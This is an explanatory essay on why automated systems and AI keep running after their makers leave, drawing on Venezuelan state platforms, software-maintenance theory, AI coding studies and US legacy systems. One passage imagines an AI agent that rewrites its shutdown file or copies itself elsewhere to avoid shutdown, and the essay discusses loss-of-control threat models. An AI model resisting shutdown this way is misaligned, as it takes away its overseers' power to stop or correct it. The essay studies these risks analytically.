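# How automated systems and AI outlast the people who built them

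## What it means for an automated system to outlast its makers

Automated systems often keep running after the people who built them have left, died or lost power. Venezuela is a recent case. By January 2026 its president, Nicolás Maduro, was in United States custody, but Sistema Patria, the platform his government used to pay subsidies and pensions, kept making payments. On 30 November it sent a bonus to military sergeants, according to 2001online's *Patria paga bono por más de 217 mil bolívares* (2026). VenApp, a phone app his government had used to collect reports on dissidents, also stayed in service. In June his successor asked people to use it to report earthquake damage and missing relatives, according to El Financiero's *Venezuela pide usar app de vigilancia contra disidentes para reportar a desaparecidos* (2026).

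The Venezuelan lawyer López Rodriguez (2026), in *When the Algorithm Survives the Autocrat*, contrasts automated systems with laws. A statute does nothing until somebody applies it and ends when a legislature repeals it, whereas a system runs until someone takes it out of service, even if any law behind it has been repealed. Much the same happens outside politics, as when an office still runs a program whose author retired years ago. These ordinary cases raise the question of whether more capable AI systems could turn this kind of inertia into lasting rule by a departed founder's aims, or into a world that people can no longer steer.

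### The terms

An automated system is software, together with the machines and routines around it, that acts without a person deciding each case. AI systems are one kind. A maker is a person or group that built the system or had it built for their purposes, so a ruler who never wrote any code and the engineers he hired can all be makers. The ruler knows what the system is for, the engineers know how it works, and they may leave decades apart. The operator is whoever runs the system now, whether or not they understand it.

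A legacy system is an old system still in use that its operator finds hard to change or replace. An opaque system is one whose behaviour nobody available can explain well enough to change the system safely. Many systems are both, but a bank may understand its forty-year-old ledger program well and keep it only because replacing it is expensive. A neural network can be opaque on the day its developers finish training it, because training produced its behaviour and no programmer wrote it down.

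Decommissioning a system takes more than switching off a server. It means taking the system out of service for good, including its data, its access rights and the services that rely on it. López Rodriguez points out that whoever holds a regime's records of political behaviour can copy and search them years later, whatever happened to the program that gathered them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stopping one component of an AI system may leave the wider process running if other machines or people still act on what it produced.

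Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as who rules or by what values, becomes stable for a very long time and hard to reverse. ("Vendor lock-in", a customer's difficulty in leaving a software supplier, is a much smaller matter.) A long-lived program does not necessarily create lock-in. An employer can run the same payroll software for fifty years without determining anything important about the future. Lock-in also does not require software, since a dynasty could in principle entrench itself without any.

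Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, clear definition in AI research and in other safety-critical industries and found none. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, reserves the term for general-purpose AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for such models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes it somewhat more broadly as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

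Neither definition mentions the harm or expense of changing or stopping a system, which is usually the whole difficulty with systems that outlast their makers. Anyone with the right password can shut down a pension platform, but hardly anyone will while the pensioners have no other way to receive their money. To cover this case, a definition has to say that people have lost control of a system when they can no longer correct, redirect or stop it without more harm or expense than they could bear. This test is demanding, so a government that could afford to replace a system but prefers to spend the money on roads is still in control of it.

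### Dependence, design and resistance

A large employer might still use a payroll program written by someone who retired long ago. The program calculates wages for thousands of people and contains special cases for overtime, allowances and old union agreements. Nobody now on the staff knows why some of these cases are there. A technician could stop the program in a minute, but then nobody would be paid. The staff could rewrite it, but every special case they misunderstood would produce wrong payslips. So the office enters the data each month and otherwise leaves the program alone.

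This is persistence by dependence, in which a system keeps running because people rely on it and would lose too much if it stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem with AI. An organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They argue that what matters is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of any formal right to withdraw.

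*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One can be in control of one goal and not of another, as the employer is in control of paying everybody on time but not of paying them on a different basis. Chin and colleagues count the inability to re-set a goal among the ways of losing control, but they add that people can keep perfect control over a goal they no longer want. The damage then appears in whatever larger purpose the old goal now obstructs, which for the employer might be a fair wage structure or a merger with a firm that pays by other rules.

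A blockchain program without an administrator persists for different reasons. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep and check, and it can hold programs as well as payments. Whoever publishes such a program can keep a special key that allows them to pause or replace it, or can publish it with no such key. Without a key, the program will respond in the same way to anyone who calls it for as long as the network runs, even if nobody depends on it. Its code may be short and public, so that every user understands it completely but still cannot control it. The program persists by design, because its makers left nobody the power to stop or alter it. It still needs people, however. Somebody has to call the program and pay the network's fee, and those who run the computers could agree to change the record or could shut them down.

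An AI agent is a language model that surrounding software connects to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. If an agent partway through a long task found a note that its operator would shut it down at noon, and then rewrote the file containing the shutdown command or copied itself to another machine, that would be persistence by resistance: a system keeps running because it acts to prevent its own shutdown or alteration. The agent need not value survival for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that continued operation may be useful for completing a task even when it is not part of the task. They add that mathematical results show that the best strategy in some models involves keeping options open or gaining power, but do not establish that systems trained in practice will adopt such strategies.

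The payroll program and the blockchain program keep running without any goal or wish of their own, and neither can detect that someone wants it to stop. The only wishes involved are those of people, such as the employees who want their wages and the author who wanted nobody to be able to interfere with the blockchain program. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about AI-mediated processes in general, which can persist because of ordinary choices about design and organisation.

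The boundary of the resistance category is slightly unclear. Engineers often pair a program with a second one that restarts it whenever it stops, and writers of malicious software do this too. Such a pair resists shutdown, but with about as much purpose as a spring that closes a door. The AI agent would differ in being able to get around an obstacle that its makers never thought of.

A useful test in doubtful cases is what happens when a person with full authority tries to stop the system. The payroll program stops, and the staff go without wages. The blockchain program has no stop command. The agent acts to defeat the attempt. A system can also be of more than one kind. People who keep their savings in the blockchain program depend on it, so they would have reason to oppose any attempt by the network to change the record.

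The *International AI Safety Report* similarly distinguishes "passive" from "active" loss of control. Passive loss occurs when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Active loss occurs when systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not anyone designed or instructed them to. Passive loss corresponds roughly to dependence and active loss to resistance, but persistence by design doesn't clearly fit either category.

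Research has focused more on active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that people could lose control of an AI system that doesn't seek power, but excludes that possibility from its review. Chin and colleagues consider this focus too narrow because they think humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) likewise allows that loss of control may build up through drift and dependency, without a single event marking it.

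### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for worrying about systems that outlast their makers runs like this:

1. People seeking power have automated systems carry out their rules.
2. Those people leave, die or fall.
3. The understanding needed to change the systems leaves with them, or never existed.
4. Other people come to depend on the systems.
5. Stopping or altering the systems then costs more than the new holders of power will pay.
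6. So the makers' rules, or rules that nobody chose, stay in force.

This argument is about systems that persist because people depend on them. It doesn't need premises 3 to 5 for a program designed to persist, because the program's rules stay in force even if people understand it well and have little need for it. It could also do without premise 4 for a system that resists shutdown.

For dependence, it takes premises 3 and 4 together to make premise 5 likely. If the new holders of power understood the systems, they could change the rules while the payments continued, so other people's reliance would protect only the payments. If nobody relied on the systems, the new holders could switch them off without understanding them. When people rely on systems that the new holders don't understand, stopping them is too harmful and altering them is too risky.

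VenApp fails this test. La Nación's *De denunciar opositores a buscar desaparecidos* (2026) traces the app from complaints about power cuts and water supply in 2022, to reports of protesters in 2024, to earthquake reports in 2026. Somebody evidently knows how to change it. López Rodriguez writes that officials can only run a scoring model or not run it, and cannot interpret it narrowly, as a court can a statute. That may well be true of a model whose parameters nobody can read, but VenApp's operators have changed its purpose more than once. It persists because the people now in charge find it useful, not because of premise 3.

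Most of the premises are ordinary facts about software and institutions. Premise 2 hardly needs evidence. Premise 1 is true of some governments, and the argument doesn't need its reference to power, because a personnel manager's rules can stay in force in the same way as a president's. Premises 3 and 4 describe a familiar condition of old software. The idea that the understanding may never have existed dates back to at least the 1970s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was writing about programs that no one understood. Systems that learn their behaviour from data make such programs much more common.

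The weak point is premise 5, which compares two amounts that both change. Replacement systems become cheaper or more expensive, old hardware fails, and a new government may be unusually rich or determined. The conclusion therefore holds for as long as premise 5 does, and how long that is can't be worked out from the argument. Premise 5 is also about what people *will* pay, whereas loss of control is about what they *could* bear. Many old systems probably survive because their operators, who could replace them, have never found it worth the trouble.

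An automated system can easily end up applying rules that nobody chose. Suppose the payroll program applies a surcharge to wages above a figure that was high when the programmer typed it in. After thirty years of inflation, nearly everyone earns more than that, so nearly everyone pays the surcharge, though neither the programmer nor any later manager decided they should.

The argument becomes conjectural when it turns to future AI. One conjecture is that rulers will hand over so much of government to AI systems that premise 1 covers most of what a state does. Another is that these systems will maintain themselves, whereas today's software needs people to patch it, pay for it and replace its machines. Two more are that they will carry a founder's purposes into situations the founder never foresaw, and that they will resist correction. Any of these could be false even if the others were true.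 Sienicki and Sienicki warn that support for one step of such a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Their warning is quite relevant here because the well-documented steps are about payroll and pensions.

### Who is in charge afterwards

Saying that a system "survived" its maker does not specify who, if anyone, now directs it. There are three possible outcomes, and discussions of the subject often conflate them.

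New people may take the system over. This has happened so far in Venezuela, where Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president in his place and the structure of his government remained, according to *Aftermath of US intervention*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The agency also notes that the foundation managing Sistema Patria sits under the vice-president's office, so the system barely had to change hands. The new holders have good reason to keep it, since one of its benefits alone covers six million households, according to 2001online's *Pagos del Sistema Patria* (2026).

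In López Rodriguez's essay, the successors to a deposed autocrat keep his automated apparatus for their own purposes, because it pays pensions and monitors streets. This fits poorly with the essay's closing image of the autocrat's most faithful servant running quietly in a data centre, which suggests that the old ruler still rules. Such a takeover can be very bad for the people subject to it, but it leaves living rulers whom others can pressure, sue or vote out.

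A system may also end up with nobody directing it, so that people lose some control without any machine gaining it. This has happened on a small scale in the payroll office, where the staff keep the program running but choose nothing about what it does. If the rules harm someone, no one can explain what they are for.

A system may also go on pursuing its founder's aims, which requires much more than keeping old rules in force. Imagine a program that withholds food parcels from everyone on a list of the founder's opponents. It will apply that rule to the same names long after those people have changed their politics or died, while new opponents still receive parcels. The list was meant to keep the founder's party in power. To serve that aim, someone or something would have to recognise opponents who emerged after the list was made and judge what to do about them. Founders have always needed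 loyal people for this, but loyal people have their own interests and eventually die. Researchers who study lock-in through AI argue that sufficiently advanced systems could take their place.

Even then it would be slightly wrong to say that the founder was in control. Chin and colleagues' definition of control includes the ability to set and re-set goals, which a dead person cannot do. If the founder had made a mistake, or would have changed his mind on seeing the results, the system would still carry on with his original aims, and living people might be unable to revise them.

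## How the understanding of a system is lost

*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), published in *Science*, gave an early version of premise 3, the claim that the understanding needed to change a system leaves with its makers or never existed. Most of the article is about how computers affect people's idea of themselves, but its second half turns to the large programs that managers, governments and armies had come to rely on. Weizenbaum contrasted these with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics. Unless Mathlab has a bug, a user who disputes its answer is disputing a mathematical theory, which the user can examine. The government and military programs, such as target selection systems in Vietnam and war games at the Pentagon, rested on no such theory. Programmers had strung techniques together until the programs worked.

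Teams of programmers built large computer systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work by the time anyone used them. The understanding of a system was therefore lost just as it came into use, and people made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly. The rules also became "immune to change", because anyone who made substantial changes without knowing the inner workings would probably break the whole system. Weizenbaum's everyday example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could change much or get rid of because too many people had come to depend on them.

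Weizenbaum also thought that nobody was answerable for the output of such systems. When his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could still read the text, imagine its author and decide that the author was wrong. The Pentagon's systems had "in a very real sense no authors", so there was nobody to disagree with. He feared something close to lock-in, in which people would hand such systems down through generations until "what counts for a fact" had long since been settled for good.

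The article gives no measurements and doesn't document any of the military examples. "Immune to change" is also too strong, since Weizenbaum himself added that the systems could still grow. Most computer users have moved off the operating systems of 1972, so many systems that looked impossible to abandon were only slow and expensive to leave.

Rosenberg (1980), one of his students, made the idea more exact in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT. She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it, for what purpose and by what standard. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but obscure to the analyst who has to modify it. Rosenberg was most interested in systems whose users cannot see how the computer's operations relate to the problem they believe it is solving. She thought that better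 programming style and proofs of correctness would do little about this, because they clarify the program but not the reasons for its design.

On this view, whether anyone understands a system depends on what they need to do with it. A ministry may employ thousands of clerks who know how to use a program but nobody who can change it. Even when no one understands a whole system, a competent programmer can sometimes safely change the wording of a letter it prints. Premise 3 may therefore be true of one change to a system and false of another.

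### What the programmers knew

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that written records could never be enough to preserve the understanding of a system. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

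Naur held that programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that nobody can do from its documents alone. They can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and what the program leaves out. They can also explain why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a new feature, they can see how it resembles something the program already does, and so where it fits. Naur thought that nobody could reduce this sense of resemblance to written rules, just as people cannot write down how they recognise a face or a tune.

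His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and a contract that entitled it to advice from the first group. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that would have wrecked the design, even though the compiler already had facilities that would have done the job and the documentation discussed them at length. The first group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without access to the first group. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

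Naur's other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years, and couldn't think of any extra documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the producer's documentation and training, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still produce useful results. Its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive by working alongside people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns from a teacher. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone. He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the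 problem from scratch, which he thought would cost no more and might cost less.

Two stories, partly second-hand, are weak evidence that something is impossible. The argument about resemblance is not decisive either, because people do learn to recognise new things from examples, and a program's code is full of examples. Naur's second group did produce the compiler it wanted, with help. The stories do support the idea of gradual damage. The programmers who took over the compiler kept changing it for ten years, and the changes more or less worked, but each one made the next harder. This seems more common than the situation Weizenbaum describes, in which people can hardly change the system at all.

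### An exception in a benefits program

Suppose a benefits office pays each couple 600 a month minus half their monthly income. The program adds up the incomes on the two partners' files, but one line first halves every income that came from district office 37. The programmer who wrote this line had learned that office 37 entered a couple's joint income twice, once under each name. A couple earning 400 appeared to earn 800, so without the line they would receive 200 a month instead of the correct 400. The programmer left no note explaining the line and later retired.

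Twenty years later, a successor finds the line. She can read it and work out exactly what it does to any payment. But she can't tell whether it corrects faulty records, carries out a concession that a minister made to a poor district, or is simply a mistake, because it would look the same in each case. If it's a correction, it should apply to the old files but not to new ones that the district enters properly. If it's a concession, it should stay until somebody with the authority withdraws it. If it's a mistake, she should delete it, and the office might ask for its money back. If she wrongly decides that it's a mistake, couples like the one above will lose half of their payment.

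She could still recover the reason by comparing some old files from office 37 with the couples' wage slips and noticing the doubled figures. But she'd have to suspect something of the kind before she looked, and the wage slips may no longer exist. A program with three hundred such lines would need three hundred investigations, many of which would turn up nothing important. She lacks a fact about a district office, which no amount of skill with computers will supply, and this is the part of Naur's argument that holds up best.

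### Why programs become harder to understand

Programmers may later add conditions to the line. If Office 37 begins to enter incomes properly, the line will overpay new claimants, so somebody restricts it to files older than a certain date. Then some couples with old files move to other districts, and somebody adds another condition to cover them. Each addition is sensible, but it gives the next programmer more to work out.

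Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who began his work on this subject at IBM, stated this pattern as a law. He and his colleague Laszlo Belady had made good progress toward a set of such laws by 1975, according to Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002). In Lehman's 1996 wording, which *Laws of Software Evolution* reproduces, a program's complexity increases as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Under a companion law, a program used in the real world becomes less and less satisfactory to its users unless people keep adapting it. Operators therefore have to keep changing a program to keep it useful, but the changes make it harder to understand unless they also pay for work to control its complexity, which users will never notice.

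The law is a generalisation about what programming teams do under pressure, although Lehman's earlier version referred to entropy, which makes it sound like physics. It's difficult to refute, because anyone who finds an old program that stayed simple can say that somebody must have worked to keep it simple. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) put maintenance at about 70 per cent of American spending on programs in 1977, and development at 30 per cent. The maintenance figure doesn't separate simplifying a program from adding to it, and only simplifying counters the trend the law describes.

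The American computer scientist Frederick Brooks explained why programmers usually can't remove this complexity. In *Essence and Accidents of Software Engineering* (1986), he observed that physicists also face very complicated objects, but trust that unifying principles underlie them. Programmers can't hope for this, because much of what they must master is arbitrary. It comes from human institutions whose rules and systems differ only because different people designed them. These differences follow from no principle, so a cleverer design cannot derive them. Brooks added that learning all this is such a burden that it "makes personnel turnover a disaster". He also noted that successful software outlives the machine it was first written for, so turnover is bound to happen.

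### Behaviour for which nobody had reasons

The successor could read the line of code about office 37. If the office had instead trained a neural network on thirty years of its own decisions, the network might well assess couples from office 37 more generously, because the old decisions favored them. But that tendency would lie in many numerical parameters, with no line of code for the successor to read.

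The developers of such a network have a theory, in Naur's sense, of its training. They can say why they chose the data and the method, but none of them ever had a reason for treating office 37 differently, and they may not know that the network does so. Weizenbaum's phrase about systems without authors describes a trained network's behaviour rather well, although it was an exaggeration when he applied it to the Pentagon, whose programs had many authors who had gone elsewhere.

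The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they rely on answers without knowing why they work. Scientists sometimes repay this debt by explaining a thing long after others have put it to use. Repaying it for the benefits program would mean finding out what one retired programmer knew. There is nobody to ask about the network, so researchers have to study its behaviour as they would a natural process.

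Interpretability research attempts this by examining the computations inside trained models. Researchers can sometimes find an internal pattern that corresponds to a feature of the input, alter it, and observe how the output changes. They use similar methods to look for hidden objectives. So far they have partly explained particular behaviours, but have not fully explained any large model. In the benefits case, a very good result would be to discover a pattern that responds to office 37 and raises the payment. Like the successor when she found the line, the investigator would then know what the system does, but would still have to find out why the caseworkers whose decisions it learned from had acted as they did.

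Weizenbaum quoted a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people might not understand how a machine worked until long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be correct but too late to be useful. An organisation that replaces its model every few months could be in this position permanently.

Operators can still change an opaque network far more easily than a forty-year-old payroll program. They can retrain it on corrected decisions or, if it is a language model, give it new instructions in plain words. But they can't easily tell whether anything else changed at the same time. They can run it on thousands of past cases and compare the results, which gives good evidence about future cases that resemble the past ones and much weaker evidence about the rest. So for neural networks, premise 3 depends on the word "safely" and on how much testing the operator can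 do.

### Code that an AI wrote

AI systems also write ordinary code, which people can read but may not have read. A programmer using a coding agent, a language model that edits files directly, mainly writes requests and reviews the results. If Naur was right that programmers build their theory by programming, these programmers may never build one.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial on the related question of whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. They did the research at the AI company Anthropic and through its fellowship programme. All 52 participants used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that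 had access to their code and could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

Those who used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. This is about 15 per cent of the available marks, though the figure in the paper is 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant made more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing their questions. It did help people finish. Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

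Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65 per cent. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so the higher scores may only reflect greater programming skill. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

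A quiz about the Trio library measures what people learned about Trio in general. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing premise 3 by asking people about their own programs. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about the code they had just submitted, with the files closed.

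| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the question about snippets, so the agent's users barely recognised their own programs. Their lower score on what a piece of code is for matters more, because Naur thought that people who have a program's theory can say why each part is there. But they did as well as the others at predicting the effects of a change, which is the ability an operator most needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how their page behaves even if they don't learn the code.

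Both groups of students then had twenty minutes to add features to their pages using only the limited chatbot, and they did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, the agent's users were held back by understanding their code less, but they started from better code, and the two effects cancelled out. People who inherit good code they half understand may therefore do no worse than people who fully understand their own mediocre code, at least for an hour or so on a small game.

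Reviewing the agent's changes did not close the gap in understanding. Even the seven students who approved its edits file by file scored below the average of the chatbot group. The students knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One of them admitted that rarely reviewing its work would be "detrimental in the long run".

Both experiments took less than a day and used models that are now old, so neither shows what a company will know about its software after five years of such work. They do make it plausible that a program can now enter service without anybody ever having had its theory, which used to happen only in very large projects. However, people who work with an agent have to put what they want into words, and an organisation could keep those words. A stored request to halve the incomes from office 37 because the office enters them twice would have saved the successor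 all her trouble. But about 79 per cent of the requests in Balepur and colleagues' study copied out the requirements of the task, and a record of such requests would show what somebody wanted but not why.

### Whether AI can restore what people forgot

The same technology may make the whole problem much smaller. If an AI can read millions of lines of old code, explain them and rewrite them in a modern language very cheaply, it hardly matters that the original programmers are gone. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, demonstrated the speed of such work in July 2026. His AI-assisted rewrite of Bun on a new technical basis covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. A human team would ordinarily need a very long time to do the same.

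But Bun was alive in Naur's sense, because its creator was directing the work and could say what any odd-looking part was for. Premise 3 is about dead programs. Many of these are in COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that banks and governments used for much of their early software. When an AI translates such a program, the new version is meant to behave exactly like the old one, which an engineer can check by running both on the same inputs. A perfect translation of the benefits program would still halve the incomes from office 37. The line that does this would be in a language young programmers know, perhaps with a tidy name, but the successor would still not know whether to delete it.

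A translation could even leave her worse off. Language models readily write comments that explain what code is for, and a model that found the line might describe it, sensibly but wrongly, as a regional hardship adjustment. A later reader couldn't tell that comment from one written by someone who knew the facts, so the translation would have replaced a visible gap in the record with a false entry.

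Besides translating, AI could search decades of memos and meeting minutes for any mention of office 37, or compare the office's files with tax records and find the doubling. This investigation was too expensive to repeat three hundred times, but it becomes affordable if the labour costs almost nothing. It works only where some evidence survives, but old institutions keep a lot of paper records.

Operators may also manage without knowing the reasons. Before deleting the line, the successor could have the new version recalculate every payment of the past ten years, list the couples who would have received less, and telephone a few of them. She might never learn what the retired programmer knew, but she would know who would lose money and how much, which is enough for many decisions. A government that wants different rules doesn't always need to know why the old ones were there. When rewriting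 a program takes little work, Naur's own advice, to discard a dead program and start again, also becomes far easier to follow. The new team would still have to learn what the program ought to do. For benefits, the statute is a reasonable place to start, though no statute would include office 37's bookkeeping.

For ordinary code, premise 3 is probably weaker than it was when Weizenbaum or Naur wrote, if the operator has good AI tools and uses them for more than translation. But someone also has to understand the new version. At the speed of the Bun port, a person reading one line a second would have to read for more than thirteen hours a day to keep up. As Rosenberg described in 1980, people who use systems like this can either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output on trust. An office that accepts a translated program on trust can keep changing it as long as it has an AI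 to do the work, but its staff may understand the new program no better than they understood the old one.

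## Why old systems that nobody understands are kept running

An operator can switch off a program that nobody understands, as long as nobody relies on it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that once a computer is part of enough of an organisation's vital activities, nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Carr's *Eliza's World*, 2008). He admitted that this was "virtually a tautology", but thought it a useful reminder that introducing a computer may be an "irreversible commitment". He also claimed that American government and business could have managed without computers after the war, but adopted them so eagerly that they soon couldn't do without them.

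Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" in the passage. It read just as well, and hardly anyone regrets that modern societies depend on printing. Kelly was right that dependence alone is no cause for alarm, but printing is a general technology. People who depend on it can print whatever they like, whereas a tax office depends on one particular set of programs, including whatever rules and mistakes its programmers put into them. Premise 4, that other people come to depend on the systems, is about this narrower kind of dependence. Premise 5 adds that stopping or altering the systems then costs more than those in charge will pay. Governments have been trying to replace such programs for decades, and their auditors have recorded the results.

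### What federal auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the government's most critical legacy systems in 2019 and 2025. For the second review, *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, GAO asked 24 large agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 systems on attributes such as age, cost and security, and picked the 11 with the highest scores. These were 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used old programming languages such as COBOL or assembly language, which is close to a machine's own instructions. Seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies couldn't fix without modernising the system.

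GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons, but described roughly what they do. Six of the 11 were:

| What the system does | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 years | 2 years |
| Processes taxes | 59 years | 1 year |
| Supports clinics and patient administration | 55 years | 1 year |
| Processes taxes (a second system) | 51 years | 6 months |
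| Monitors radiation | 51 years | 16 years |
| Helps to operate dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years |

The agencies that run the first four systems had bought new machines quite recently but kept the old programs. Whoever runs the defence contracts system must have moved it to new hardware at least once, and probably several times. These operators were maintaining their systems, but they spent the money on hardware, which was the part they knew how to replace.

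The list can't show how common such systems are, because agencies nominated their worst ones and GAO's scoring favoured older ones. GAO says nobody knows the extent of legacy technology in the federal government. Agencies typically report spending about 80 per cent of their technology budgets on operating and maintaining existing systems, but this includes nearly new ones.

The 2019 review is more useful for testing premise 5, because GAO checked what had happened to its systems by February 2025. Agencies had finished modernising 3 of the 10 most critical systems and 28 of the 65 on the wider list. Of the rest of the wider list, they had started on 34 and had not begun three. So operators did pay for modernisation in 28 cases, and were at least trying to modernise in most of the others. But modernisation was still unfinished for all four systems that were over 40 years old in 2019, though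 ten systems are too few to establish that age was the reason. The health department expected to finish modernising its system in 2035, when it will be about 65 years old.

Agencies mostly cited money when explaining to GAO why their plans were missing or incomplete. The Defense Department had a 2015 plan to modernise its contracts system but never carried it out because the funding went to higher-level priorities. The department seems able to replace the system but keeps choosing to do other things first.

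### The Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept individual Americans' tax accounts in the Individual Master File since the 1960s. Virtually every other IRS system depends on the file's output, directly or indirectly, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). The IRS collects more than $4.9 trillion a year, so the file is about as close as a real system comes to Weizenbaum's indispensable component.

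In 2009 the IRS abandoned one plan to replace the file and started on another, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. An important stage of the second plan slipped from 2014 to 2023. By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on it and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028.

The most complex part of the job involved two programs that post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settle them. In 2016 the IRS set up a project to rewrite them in Java, a modern language, as the Individual Tax Processing Engine. It planned to switch over in January 2025. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, cites an IRS estimate that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. The IRS delayed the switch anyway.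 Its commissioner, Danny Werfel, said in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) that it would wait until after the tax season "out of an abundance of caution".

In March 2025 the IRS told GAO that it had paused all its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities. The IRS later drafted nine initiatives to replace the 23 existing programmes, but has not made the details public, according to Brookings' *Modernization and technology*. The new engine survived the pause and has carried out critical processing runs since mid-2025, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. After 17 years, the second plan has replaced the hardest programs, but other parts of the file are still in assembly language, and the IRS plans to go on converting them in 2026 and 2027.

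Congress changes the tax law often, and IRS programmers change the old code to match, so the officials of the 1960s no longer decide what Americans owe. But the file's original design has outlasted its rules. GAO noted in 2023 that the IRS could not get a real-time view of a taxpayer's account, because the file processes transactions in scheduled runs. That was a reasonable way to use a computer in the 1960s. Nobody would choose it now, but taxpayers and staff still have to wait for the next run.

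### Why replacement takes so long

A system whose output others can read tends to gain users its operator doesn't know about. For example, a benefits office's program might write a file of payments each night, which a housing department's program, written fifteen years ago, reads to set rents. The people who arranged this have left. If the benefits office replaces its program and the new file has its columns in a different order, tenants will be charged the wrong rent. The benefits office couldn't have found this problem by reading its own code, because the connection appears only in the housing department's code. It could monitor which programs open the file, but one that runs once a year would be easy to miss.

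The second difficulty is that the old code may be the only complete description of what the system does. The IRS therefore judged its new engine mainly by whether its output matched that of the old one. According to TIGTA, testers sorted the mismatches into errors in the new Java code, faults or inconsistencies in the old file, and "acceptable differences", which the IRS would leave alone after checking that they did not harm downstream systems.

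Checking that a new program's results match the old one's is a sensible test when millions of refunds depend on them, but it also preserves the old program's mistakes unless somebody notices and decides to fix them. AI translation of old code has the same limitation. The makers' rules can therefore outlast their program. An operator who wants different rules would do better to copy the old behaviour first and change it afterwards, because otherwise testers can't tell an intended difference from a mistake. Changing the rules then becomes a second project, which may never get funding.

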